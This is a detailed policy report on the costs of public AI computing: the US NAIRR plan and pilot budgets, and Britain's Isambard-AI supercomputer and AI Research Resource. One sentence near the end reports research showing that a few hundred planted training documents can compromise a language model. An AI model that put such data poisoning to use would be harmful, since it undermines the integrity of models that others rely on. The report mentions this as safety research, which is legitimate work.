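# What National Public AI Computing Programmes Cost, and What They Imply for a Joint International Facility

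## What a price tag for public AI computing includes

Public AI computing programmes give researchers, start-ups and government bodies access to the specialised processors used to build and run AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes between programmes that build their own facilities, networks of smaller sites, and vouchers or subsidies for computing rented from commercial providers. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and India have each published a price for a programme of this kind.

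Interest in sharing such machines across borders has grown during 2026. In September the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers together, launched a network with Latin America and the Caribbean (EuroHPC JU, *Europe and Latin America strengthen digital ties with High-Performance Computing and AI*, 2026). Canada joined EuroHPC on 30 October, so its researchers and firms can now apply for time on JUPITER, a large machine in Germany. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said, "It means access to a compute power no one can build alone" (McLauchlan, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026). Canada also plans its own public supercomputer under a C$890 million programme but has not yet chosen who will run it.

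The published figures for national programmes are hard to use in budgeting a centre that several countries would own together, because they cover different things. One covers hardware, another covers six years of service, and some are amounts that nobody has yet agreed to pay.

### What the centre is for

Most of the cost of a public AI computing centre depends on its size, which depends on its purpose. For a centre that gives researchers access, planners estimate the size by multiplying the number of users by the computing time each will get. The plan for a US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (NAIRR Task Force, 2023), set an initial target of giving each of 50,000 researchers 1,000 hours on a computer with four GPUs (the most common type of AI processor). Providing those hours over one year would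 take about 23,000 GPUs running day and night.

The computing needed for testing is harder to estimate because it depends on how many models arrive and how fast the testers must report. A testing centre runs models that companies have already trained, so it needs enough chips to hold the largest of them and to run many trials at once. The British government intended Isambard-AI, its largest public AI machine, partly for this use. The University of Bristol's purchase notice, which BidStats reposted as *Isambard AI* (2023), lists support for the government's Frontier AI safety taskforce as one of the machine's purposes.

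Training the most capable models takes far more computing power than an access centre provides. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could produce competitive models by pooling their computing. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the largest single training run could use the computing power of 2.5 million H100s within two years of the hub's launch, if trends held. The price of a machine with 5,000 chips is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a training centre, though a fair one for an access centre.

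### Units of computing

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Developers use large fleets of them for research, for training models and for running the finished models behind their products, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, so a machine with 1,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, has 2,000 H100-equivalents. A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training runs are measured in total FLOP and machine speed in FLOP per second.

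An invented job shows how the units connect. A team takes 1,000 H100s for 30 days, which is 720,000 GPU-hours. The peak speed of an H100 is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the value in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which assumes the 8-bit numbers that most leading developers use for training. Real programs run below the peak, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. If the team reaches 40 per cent of it, the total work is

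1,000 chips × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Supercomputer builders usually quote speed for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulation needs and AI training mostly does not. In its press release *UK Government invests £225m to create UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023), the manufacturer HPE promised that Isambard-AI would have over 5,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and perform 200 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁷) calculations per second. Each GH200 contains a GPU of the H100 family, and 5,000 H100s have a combined 8-bit peak of about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, fifty times the quoted speed. "Exascale", a label for machines that perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, also refers to 64-bit operations, so it is a poor measure of AI capacity.

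Utilisation has at least three meanings. The 40 per cent above is a share of peak speed. Managers of shared machines more often mean the share of available hours that users fill. If users fill 90 per cent of the hours with programs that run at 40 per cent of peak, the machine delivers 36 per cent of its theoretical maximum arithmetic. Epoch AI's data centre cost model uses a "utilization rate" of 71 per cent to mean the average share of a site's power capacity that its equipment draws.

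### Capital cost and operating cost

Capital cost is the one-off cost of chips, network, storage, building and power connection. For large commercial data centres, Epoch AI puts it at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment: $26 billion for servers and their network, and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. Operating cost is the yearly cost of electricity, staff, maintenance and user support. Electricity is the easiest part to work out. A one-gigawatt site would pay about $590 million a year for it under Epoch AI's assumptions that the site draws 71 per cent of its capacity, adds 14 per cent to that for cooling and other overhead, and pays 8.34 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

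Accountants put both costs on a yearly basis by spreading capital over the life of the equipment, with interest. In Epoch AI's model, each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents to the yearly cost, each dollar spent on buildings adds 13 cents, and the full cost of the one-gigawatt site comes to about $8.5 billion a year. That total depends heavily on how long the chips last. It is about $13 billion a year if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven.

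Repaying the capital takes roughly $7.8 billion of that $8.5 billion, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the server price each year for running the site. The NAIRR Task Force, drawing on the experience of federally funded computing centres, allowed much more for operations, up to 20 per cent of the purchase price a year. Over six years that adds 120 per cent, so it advised splitting each six-year award into about 45 per cent for purchase and 55 per cent for operation. The two figures probably differ because they describe different kinds of site. Epoch AI models a commercial site with few staff per chip and no outside researchers to support, while the Task Force had in mind centres hundreds of times smaller, with about $90 million of hardware. The Task Force's ceiling is the safer starting point for a joint centre with academic users.

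### Five kinds of figure

Journalists and officials quote five kinds of figure as "the cost" of public AI computing: a planner's estimate, a sum voted by a legislature, a signed contract, the cost of a finished machine, and an hourly rate from a tender. These figures differ in who has made a commitment and what they have committed to.

A planner's estimate does not commit anyone to spending money. The NAIRR Task Force estimated $2.6 billion over six years from expected users and past computing prices, but Congress would still have had to authorise the programme and then separately appropriate the money. Ministers' announcements can be even less firm. When Canada presented a data centre plan with the telecoms company TELUS, it had distributed no formal funding and had only non-binding memoranda with industry, according to Digital Watch's *Canada advances sovereign AI data centre strategy with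 TELUS*. This seems to be common. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects by a Washington think tank, found a "substantial gap between intent and action".

When a legislature votes a sum, it permits spending up to a limit. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the law behind EuroHPC, set the EU's contribution at "up to" €3.08 billion, on condition that participating states at least match it. If they fall short, the European Commission may reduce or stop the EU's contribution. Besides machines, the ceiling covered up to €900 million for research and innovation and €92 million for administration. The limit can also change, as the EU has since amended the law.

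A signed contract binds a supplier to deliver a specified machine at a stated price. It provides the first figure that a budget can rely on with some confidence, but it covers only some of the costs. On 18 November 2025 two public bodies published prices for the same French supercomputer, Alice Recoque, that differed by €199 million. EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) gave €354.8 million for acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance. *EuroHPC JU and the Jules Verne consortium selected Eviden* (2025), from GENCI, the French agency that manages the project, gave €554 million "over five years of operations". GENCI did not itemise the difference. If all of it is running cost, it is about €40 million a year, or 11 per cent of the contract, which is plausible given the American ceiling of 20 per cent. Before the contract, GENCI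 had quoted a "total cost of ownership" of more than €544 million. The Council's regulation defines that term as acquisition plus operating costs, including maintenance, until the machine changes owner or goes out of service, and does not mention the building.

The figure quoted for a finished machine is often its original budget, even after the bills have arrived. insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA 'Isambard-AI' Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025) gave the same £225 million in July 2025 that HPE had announced twenty months earlier. The purchase notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, gave a value of £175.9 million before value added tax (VAT), though this was an advance notice and the final contract may differ. Tax at 20 per cent would bring it to £211 million. It is unclear from either announcement what the other £14 million paid for. Spending also continued after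 the launch. In January 2026 the university awarded Dell an £11.6 million contract for storage to serve Isambard-AI and a sister machine (Contracts Finder, 2026). Finding the true cost of a finished machine therefore requires the owner's accounts.

A tendered hourly rate is the price at which a supplier offers one GPU for one hour, and India's AI Mission buys computing this way. The supplier must recover the cost of chips, building, electricity and staff from the rate, so it covers more than a hardware contract does, but the government owns none of the machines when the agreement ends. The rate is fixed for the length of the agreement, while the total depends on how many hours the government pays for. At $2 an hour, 10,000 GPUs cost $175 million for a full year, or half that if the government pays only for hours used and users fill half of them.

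Some quoted rates do not come from tenders and are weaker evidence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that training one of its models cost $5.576 million, assuming a rate of $2 per GPU-hour, which implies about 2.8 million GPU-hours. Mytton quotes the $5.576 million figure in *Data center energy and AI in 2025* and warns that it is not the fully loaded cost.

### A checklist for the headline sum

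A programme's price tag is the headline sum a government attaches to it, and can include or omit any of the items below. The cases come from the programmes and models above.

| Item | What to ask | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Does the sum pay for a new hall, for adapting an old one, or for neither? | The hall for Alice Recoque needed 67 steel pillars under its floor; GENCI does not say whether the €554 million includes them |
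| Power connection | Who pays for substations and extra capacity? | The same hall gained 24 megawatts of electrical capacity |
| Storage | Is it in the main contract? | Bristol bought storage separately in 2026 |
| Network | Only the links between chips, or also the lines to the outside? | Epoch AI costs external cabling as a separate item |
| Staff and user support | Who helps users, and from which budget? | The NAIRR Task Force set aside $15 million a year for central training and user support |
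| Electricity | At what price, and for what average draw? | About $590 million a year for one gigawatt at average US prices |
| Maintenance | Is it part of the purchase or of the running cost? | The Alice Recoque contract includes it |
| Years covered | How many years of operation, and does the sum replace old chips? | Five years for Alice Recoque; six for NAIRR, with new machines every two years |
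| Tax | Before or after VAT? | One small Isambard design contract was £48,042 before tax and £57,650 after |
| Partners' contributions | Is this the whole cost or one payer's share? | The EU pays half of the Alice Recoque contract; France, the Netherlands and Greece pay the rest |

The tax case comes from a notice on Find a Tender, *Design and Build Consultant including Planning Application Services and Principal Designer Role* (2026).

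Together, these items can double a price, even when each looks modest. For example, a university might install a hypothetical 5,000-chip machine in a hall it already owns.

| What the sum counts | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and the network between them, before tax | €100 million | €100 million |
| Storage | €5 million | €105 million |
| Adapting the hall and its power connection | €20 million | €125 million |
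| Tax of 20 per cent on these purchases | €25 million | €150 million |
| Five years of electricity, staff and maintenance at €10 million a year, tax included | €50 million | €200 million |

The supplier can truthfully say that the machine costs €100 million, while the university can truthfully say that it costs €200 million. The price per chip is therefore €20,000 or €40,000. If running costs were €20 million a year, or 20 per cent of the server price, the total would reach €250 million.

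Sharing costs with partners can reduce the announced figure further. Suppose a second country pays half of the €200 million in return for half of the computing time. The host's finance ministry would then announce €100 million. This is the same as the supplier's figure, but it would cover half of the servers, storage, building work, tax and running costs.

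## The US National AI Research Resource, budgeted from expected users

The budget for the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started from the number of people expected to use it. In a 2020 law, Congress ordered a study of whether and how the government should give researchers and students shared access to AI computing and data. The NAIRR Task Force, twelve experts drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations, studied the question for eighteen months and published its plan in January 2023. It estimated that the programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

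Congress has never funded the programme on that scale. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, it provided $30 million, and companies supplied part of the computing free of charge. "The cost of NAIRR" can therefore mean either the estimate for a service that does not exist or the budget of the much smaller current one.

### Where the $2.6 billion comes from

The plan divides the money into three parts.

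| Part of the budget | Yearly amount | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity | $70 million in the first year, then $60 million | $370 million |
| External evaluation | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million in the first year, then $440 million | $2.65 billion |

The Task Force rounded the total down to $2.6 billion. It also drafted a bill for Congress that would have authorised $440 million a year for six years.

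Resource providers are the universities, federal laboratories and cloud companies that would supply the computing, along with data sets, software and training. The operating entity is an organisation outside government that would combine these into one service. It would set common rules, answer users' questions and run the website where they apply for computing time, but it would not run all the machines itself. Its $60 million a year covers $15 million for training and user support, $15 million for its own technical development, $15 million for governance and other expenses, $10 million for the website and the links between providers, and $5 million for data.

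Congress would have funded the operating entity and the evaluation through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which most Task Force members wanted to house the programme. The $2.25 billion would have gone to several agencies, each funding its own providers.

New providers would join every two years, with $750 million for each round and awards lasting up to six years. Three rounds make up the $2.25 billion. After that, each new round would replace the oldest third of the capacity.

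This schedule pushes part of the service beyond the six-year budget period. If the rounds start operating at the beginning of years 1, 3 and 5, they will provide six, four and two years of service before the budget ends, which is 12 of the 18 years that the money buys. The programme would reach full capacity only in year 5 and would average two-thirds of full capacity over the six years. The plan is inconsistent on this point, since one passage puts full capacity near the end of year 2, when only the first round would be operating.

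### How the running cost sets the split

It is easy to mistake the $750 million in each round for a hardware budget, but more than half of it would pay for running the machines. The 45/55 split within each award follows from the Task Force's 20 per cent ceiling on yearly running costs. If a machine costs *P* to buy, and a share *r* of that price to run each year for *n* years, the total cost is

*P* × (1 + *r* × *n*),

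and the purchase takes up 1 ÷ (1 + *r* × *n*) of the total. With *r* at 0.20 and *n* at 6, that is 1 ÷ 2.2, or 45.5 per cent.

The plan's largest award, $200 million, divides this way into $90.9 million to buy a machine and $109.1 million to run it, which the Task Force rounded to $90 million and $110 million. The Task Force also wanted at least six awards in each round, so the average award could not exceed $125 million. If three providers received the maximum, the others would have to share the remaining $150 million.

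Across a whole round, the same split leaves about $340 million for hardware, or about $1 billion over three rounds. That is 39 per cent of the full $2.65 billion. The real figure would probably be lower, because some providers would offer training or data and buy almost no equipment.

The purchase share depends heavily on both inputs. If running costs were 10 per cent a year, the share would rise to 62.5 per cent. If they stayed at 20 per cent but the owner replaced the machine after four years, the share would be 55.6 per cent.

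The Task Force used a similar rule of thumb for the operating entity, citing experience that running a complex computing network costs about 20 per cent of the value of its resources each year. Its figure of $60 million is 16 per cent of the providers' yearly $375 million. The budget therefore includes operating costs both at each site and at the centre.

### Testing the price per user

To estimate what users would need, the Task Force looked at what one federal agency, which it did not name, had spent on advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021. Researchers had asked for more time than the agency's machines could supply. The Task Force calculated that an adequate supply would have cost just over $1 billion. The agency had about 19,000 users, working on about 2,300 projects with $6 billion of federal research money between them. From these numbers come two rates:

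- about $53,000 of computing per user, or $53 million per 1,000 users;
- about $169 million of computing per $1 billion of research funding.

The $1 billion is more than the agency spent. The Task Force put the excess demand, or "oversubscription", at about 125 per cent. If that means requests came to 1.25 times the supply, actual spending was about $800 million. If it means requests exceeded the supply by 125 per cent, spending was closer to $450 million. The $53,000 per user is therefore an estimate of what it would have cost to meet demand over six years, or about $8,800 per user per year.

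NAIRR was meant to serve 150,000 users at full size. At $53,000 each, they would need about $8 billion of computing, three and a half times the $2.25 billion budgeted for it. The 50,000 users of the initial phase would need $2.65 billion, which equals the whole six-year budget. The Task Force may have sized the budget for 50,000 people and hoped it would be enough for 150,000, but it did not set out such a calculation, and the match could be a coincidence.

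It assumed that every federally funded AI researcher would use the resource to some extent, and that the average user would need about as much computing as a typical user of existing machines. It then took the two rates "into account", along with its expectation that AI research would keep growing fast. But it gave no formula for getting from these assumptions to $2.25 billion, which works out at $15,000 for each of the 150,000 users.

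The budget is in 2022 dollars and, according to a note, allows for neither inflation nor any decline in GPU prices, so falling chip prices cannot explain the lower figure. Free capacity is a more likely explanation, since the Task Force wanted owners of existing machines to join without new money and companies to contribute computing in return for access. Many users, particularly students, might also need much less than the average. The Task Force did not estimate the size of either effect.

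The number of users is even less certain than the price. In an analysis for the Task Force, the Science and Technology Policy Institute found 404,858 researchers at US institutions who had published at least one AI-related work between 2016 and 2021, but only 14,619 who had published five or more. At $53,000 each, the smaller group would need about $0.8 billion of computing and the larger group about $21 billion. A budget based on expected users can therefore vary by a factor of almost 28, depending on who counts as a user.

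### Turning hours into machines

The plan also gives its capacity in hours on "nodes", computers with four GPUs each, which provides a second way to check the budget. The Task Force set a goal of 48 to 60 million node-hours for the initial phase and 140 to 180 million at full capacity. It did not state the period these totals cover, but they appear to be yearly, because it described the initial capacity as enough for 25,000 ordinary users plus up to 40 teams "per year" working at the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.

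A year has 8,760 hours, so a node that never stops supplies 8,760 node-hours.

| Phase | Users at 1,000 hours each | Node-hours per year | Nodes running without pause | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 50,000 | 48–60 million | 5,500–6,800 | 22,000–27,000 |
| Full capacity | 150,000 | 140–180 million | 16,000–20,500 | 64,000–82,000 |

These are minimum numbers. If users filled 90 per cent of the available hours, full capacity would take 71,000 to 91,000 GPUs.

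The budget looks small for so many machines. At full capacity the providers would receive $375 million a year and supply about 150 million node-hours. That is $2.50 per four-GPU node-hour, or 63 cents per GPU-hour, including electricity and staff. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own training run, the same hours would cost $1.2 billion a year, though that price was for faster chips. The hardware budget comes to between $12,000 and $16,000 per GPU, which would also have to cover servers, network and storage.

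If the hours were a total for all six years, 11,000 to 14,000 GPUs would be enough, and the price would be $3.75 per GPU-hour. That price is high for a public machine, and a six-year total fits the wording less well, so the yearly reading is better. But on the yearly reading, $2.25 billion is an optimistic price for the promised capacity. The budget also came out too small in the test by users.

Node-hours are a poor measure of what users could do with the machines. In the initial phase, the 25,000 ordinary users would take 25 million of the 48 to 60 million node-hours. Dividing the rest among 40 teams gives each team between 2.3 and 3.5 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's training run, for a model several years newer than GPT-3, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours. Newer chips do more work per hour, so later rounds of the plan would add more computing than earlier ones, even though each round adds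 the same number of hours. To provide for large models, the Task Force separately required that at least one machine be able to train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### The pilot and its donated computing

In January 2024 NSF opened a pilot. The Task Force had proposed one as a stopgap that would give researchers time on existing machines until the full resource opened in the second year. The full resource did not follow, leaving only the pilot. It was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026).

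Much of what the pilot offers comes from donors. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for bids to run the programme, lists 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. They contribute computing, data, AI models, software licences and expertise in kind. NSF doesn't put a price on these contributions, so nobody can work out the pilot's full cost from its public budget. A planner who used that budget as a model would leave out an unknown share of the computing.

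The pilot has reached far fewer people than the plan foresaw. After 18 months it had connected over 400 research teams and educators with AI resources, according to NSF's call for bids. After two and a half years the number was about 900, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), written for the San Diego Supercomputer Center. NSF counts over 800 research projects and "thousands of innovators and students". Even if each team had ten people, 900 teams would amount to 9,000 users, less than a fifth of the 50,000 in the plan's initial phase.

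### What Congress has voted

For fiscal 2026, the House bill gave the pilot $25 million (Council of Graduate Schools, *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025) and the Senate bill gave it $30 million (Council of Graduate Schools, *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025). In January 2026 the two chambers agreed on $30 million, within a total of $8.75 billion for NSF, according to *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. The bill has since become law.

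The $30 million is 7 per cent of the $440 million a year in the plan. The plan spread the providers' money over several agencies, so a fairer comparison may be with the $65 million a year that NSF alone was to receive for the operating entity and the evaluation. The $30 million is less than half of that. If NSF spent all of it on computing, it would cover about 3,400 researchers at the historical rate of $8,800 per user per year.

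NSF spends $700 million a year on training AI researchers and building research infrastructure for them, according to the Association of American Universities' *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026). The NAIRR pilot's appropriation equals about 4 per cent of that sum. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, NSF called the pilot a "proof of concept" for a potential full resource. A coalition of science groups described NAIRR as "currently in a small pilot phase" in a letter to House appropriators that the American Institute of Physics (AIP) quotes.

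The amount for fiscal 2027 is still undecided. The President asked for $3.96 billion for the whole of NSF, a cut of almost 55 per cent. The House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion in May. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) describes several instructions on AI in the report accompanying the bill but no separate sum for NAIRR.

The Senate's appropriators published their draft on 12 November, with a modest increase for NSF, according to McKenzie (2026) in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee wants to support. Temporary funding for the agencies runs out on 11 December, and negotiations continue, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails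 and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

A separate bill, the CREATE AI Act, would establish NAIRR in law, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 to send the bill to the full House.

### The operations centre

In September 2026 NSF announced a five-year, $35 million award for an operations centre to run the permanent programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre will build a national website for users, coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources, and offer training and support. These are largely the tasks that the Task Force gave to its operating entity.

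The award averages $7 million a year, compared with the $60 million in the plan. That is less than the $10 million a year the Task Force set aside for just the website and the links between providers.

Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) reported that NSF would spend $35 million "annually" for up to five years, which would total $175 million. But NSF's call for bids gives $35 million as the limit for the whole period, and Bruch also gives $35 million as the total for the award.

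Comparing $7 million with $60 million somewhat overstates the gap, because the new centre has a narrower job than the plan described. NSF will not pay the centre to carry out research projects, while the plan included $15 million a year for technical development. Without that item, the plan's figure is $45 million, still more than six times as much. Separately funded teams now run parts of the pilot, and the centre must prepare to take over their work. Central operations therefore now cost more than $7 million a year, though NSF does not say how much more. NSF will review the centre after two years and may later give it more duties or renew the award for another five years.

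The centre will not buy or operate the machines researchers use, or choose who supplies them, so its $35 million covers only coordination. A planner could compare that figure with the $370 million for the operating entity, but not with the $2.25 billion for providers.

### Federal computing outside the programme

Some of the computing for NAIRR's users will come from other parts of the federal budget. The Texas centre also leads a separate NSF project, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility. The centre's director, Dan Stanzione, told Bruch that it will provide computing and data infrastructure that NAIRR users will need for "discovery at scale". NSF also runs a programme of state and regional AI hubs, which will bring in state governments, industry and philanthropy to widen access to computing.

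Much larger sums may go to the Department of Energy, which owns several of the country's biggest research computers. The President's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the department's Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, according to the newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. That averages $171 million per machine, almost twice the $90 million of hardware in NAIRR's largest planned award. The total is more than the roughly $1 billion the Task Force's plan left for hardware over six years. Congress may reject or change the request. The machines would also belong to the laboratories, and researchers elsewhere would benefit only to the extent that the department gave them computing time.

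In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, pledged $5 billion for AI in science. Little of this seems to be additional money. Kratsios told a House committee that it would come from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The pledge is for the use of AI in research generally, so it cannot be counted as a computing budget.

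## Isambard-AI and the UK AI Research Resource, bought as single machines

The British government bought most of its public AI computing as one machine. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and cost £225 million, or about £41,000 per chip. The suppliers sized the machine by fitting as many chips as they could into the five megawatts of electricity available at the site, whereas the NAIRR Task Force had started from the number of expected users.

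Isambard-AI is the largest part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of supercomputers that British academics, companies and public bodies can use free of charge. It has been in full service since August 2025, so a planner can compare its price with its actual hardware and timetable and a year of use.

### The hardware

*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), which three of the machine's designers wrote while the first chips were being switched on, describes the hardware. Each GH200 chip joins an H100 GPU to a general-purpose processor. Four GH200s form a node, and the machine has 1,362 nodes. The chips in a node share about 864 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, so a fairly large model fits on a single node. Each chip also has its own network card, which carries 200 gigabits per second, because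 thousands of chips training a model together have to exchange results constantly.

Two storage systems together hold nearly 25 petabytes. The larger one should read data at up to 2,500 gigabytes per second, which lets users load training data and save copies of a partly trained model without leaving the chips idle for long. The smaller one is for sensitive data and users who need to keep their work separate from other users' work.

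Isambard-AI has hardly any building around it. It stands in a car park at the National Composites Centre, on a science park at the edge of Bristol, in a modular data centre that HPE delivered in prefabricated parts. The data centre looks like four large shipping containers and has no offices or toilets. The site measures about 550 square metres, including transformers and cooling plant. Liquid flows through the computing hardware and carries the heat outdoors, so cooling adds only about 6 per cent to the computer's energy use. The university puts the figure for older, air-cooled supercomputers at 90 to 100 per cent. The facility's total power of five megawatts works out at about 0.9 kilowatts per chip.

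The designers gave the machine's speed as 21 exaFLOP per second (2.1 × 10¹⁹) for 8-bit numbers. Using Epoch AI's value for the H100, the same chips reach 10.8 exaFLOP per second. The designers used Nvidia's higher rating, which assumes that half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. Most training programs cannot use this shortcut. The British government also uses the higher rating in its plans, so its exaFLOP figures need to be halved for comparison with Epoch AI's.

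### What the £225 million covers

The £225 million appears to cover the machine and its data centre but not their running costs. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the hardware investment at over £200 million, including the modular data centre and its power and cooling plant, and expected a total of over £300 million with running costs for five to six years of service. When the machine opened, TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* reported that the government was paying £225 million to build it and another £75 million to run it for five years. TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* described the £225 million as the bill for "building, delivering and rolling out" the machine.

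The government pays for both the purchase and the running of Isambard-AI through a single grant. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description* lists hardware, software, installation, site preparation, utilities, security and staff among the costs the grant covers. It gives no amounts, so the split between purchase and running costs relies on figures from the designers and press reports.

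Two different £300 million totals are easy to confuse because both split into £225 million and £75 million. In November 2023 the government had announced £300 million for the whole AIRR, and ITPro's *UK supercomputer boom as HPE and Dell receive funding* divided this into £225 million for Isambard-AI and £75 million for Dawn, a machine in Cambridge. The designers' estimate was for Isambard-AI alone, with the £75 million covering five years of operation. If the government's £300 million had to cover that too, nothing would be left for Dawn, so the estimate is good evidence that the running costs come on top of the announced funding.

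Running costs of £15 million a year equal 6.7 per cent of the purchase price, a third of the ceiling that the NAIRR Task Force allowed. Using five megawatts for a year takes 43.8 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost £8.8 million at an assumed price of 20 pence each. That leaves about £6 million for everything else, including the Bristol centre's staff of about 35, who also look after a smaller machine. The £15 million is plausible but leaves little for repairs, though HPE's contract may include maintenance, as the contract for Alice Recoque does.

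The chips account for well over half of the purchase price. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, values them at about £25,000 each, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. At that rough figure, the 5,448 chips are worth about £136 million, and the other £89 million would have paid for the network, storage, data centre, installation and any tax.

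The price covers little or none of the grid connection and storage that a new centre would need. The university already had a site with five megawatts of power, so the project did not have to wait for a large new grid connection. The machine came with two storage systems, and the centre is adding another large one, the Bristol AI Data Facility.

### From the first call to full service

The government moved from its first call with the university to announcing the award in under four weeks.

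| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | An independent review recommends a national AI research resource; the government announces £100 million for it |
| July 2023 | Computing centres receive an enquiry about hosting a large machine within 12 months; Bristol proposes one with 3,000 GPUs |
| 18 August 2023 | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) holds its first call with Bristol, and later asks for the largest machine that five megawatts can supply |
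| 13 September 2023 | The government announces the award |
| Mid-October 2023 | The university awards the contract to HPE |
| 11 March 2024 | The modular data centre for the first phase arrives |
| 26 March 2024 | The first 168 chips start up |
| Early 2025 | HPE installs the other 5,280 chips |
| July 2025 | The full machine opens |
| August 2025 | Regular users begin work |

The 168-chip phase was a test bed. Bristol was already installing Isambard 3, a machine without GPUs, in a modular data centre on the same site, and the team adapted the data centre design to hold one cabinet of GH200s. The new data centre took 24 hours to assemble, and the chips were running two weeks after it arrived on an empty concrete base. The designers expected the first users in May or June 2024, though the university later dated the pilot projects to late 2024.

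The full machine missed the grant's schedule, under which it should have been operational by 30 September 2024, with research starting that December. Regular users arrived eight months after that. Even so, the project took 23 months from the first call, and the university says machines of this size usually take three to five years.

The delay may also reduce what the government gets for its money. The grant was meant to pay for five years of service and ends in December 2029. Counting from August 2025, that leaves less than four and a half years, unless the government uses its option to extend the grant by a year.

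The project moved quickly because officials had money ready and looked specifically for a host with spare space and power, and the Bristol team was already buying a similar system. The science park could also expect planning permission in eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre, and HPE could build the data centre in a factory while contractors prepared the ground. Another buyer could order a modular data centre, but would need to already have an experienced team and a site with five megawatts of unused power, so the Bristol timetable is close to the best case for a new centre.

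### Who uses it

The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year. Olson (2026), who visited the site, reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that it runs at over 90 per cent of capacity. If that means 90 per cent of the available hours, users get about 43 million GPU-hours a year, or nearly 11,000 each. The NAIRR plan aimed for 4,000 GPU-hours per researcher, on slower chips.

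Spreading £300 million over five years and 4,000 users gives £15,000 (about $20,000) per user per year, compared with the historical American rate of $8,800. If the number of users keeps growing, the cost per user will fall, but so will the computing time each user gets.

A committee at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, decides who gets computing time. It ranks applications by quality and checks them against government priorities. About three-quarters of the time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies, most of them small or medium-sized. The projects include language models that work in Welsh and Cornish, and a system that uses cameras to detect early signs of illness in dairy cows.

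DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised dedicated access for the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, and for the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million public fund for start-ups. In one project with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute showed how a few hundred planted documents in the training data can compromise a language model. Companies backed by the fund can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. An award of that size equals the entire machine for almost eight days, so allocations vary widely around the average of 11,000 GPU-hours per user. A training run like DeepSeek's, at 2.8 million GPU-hours, would fill the machine for three weeks.

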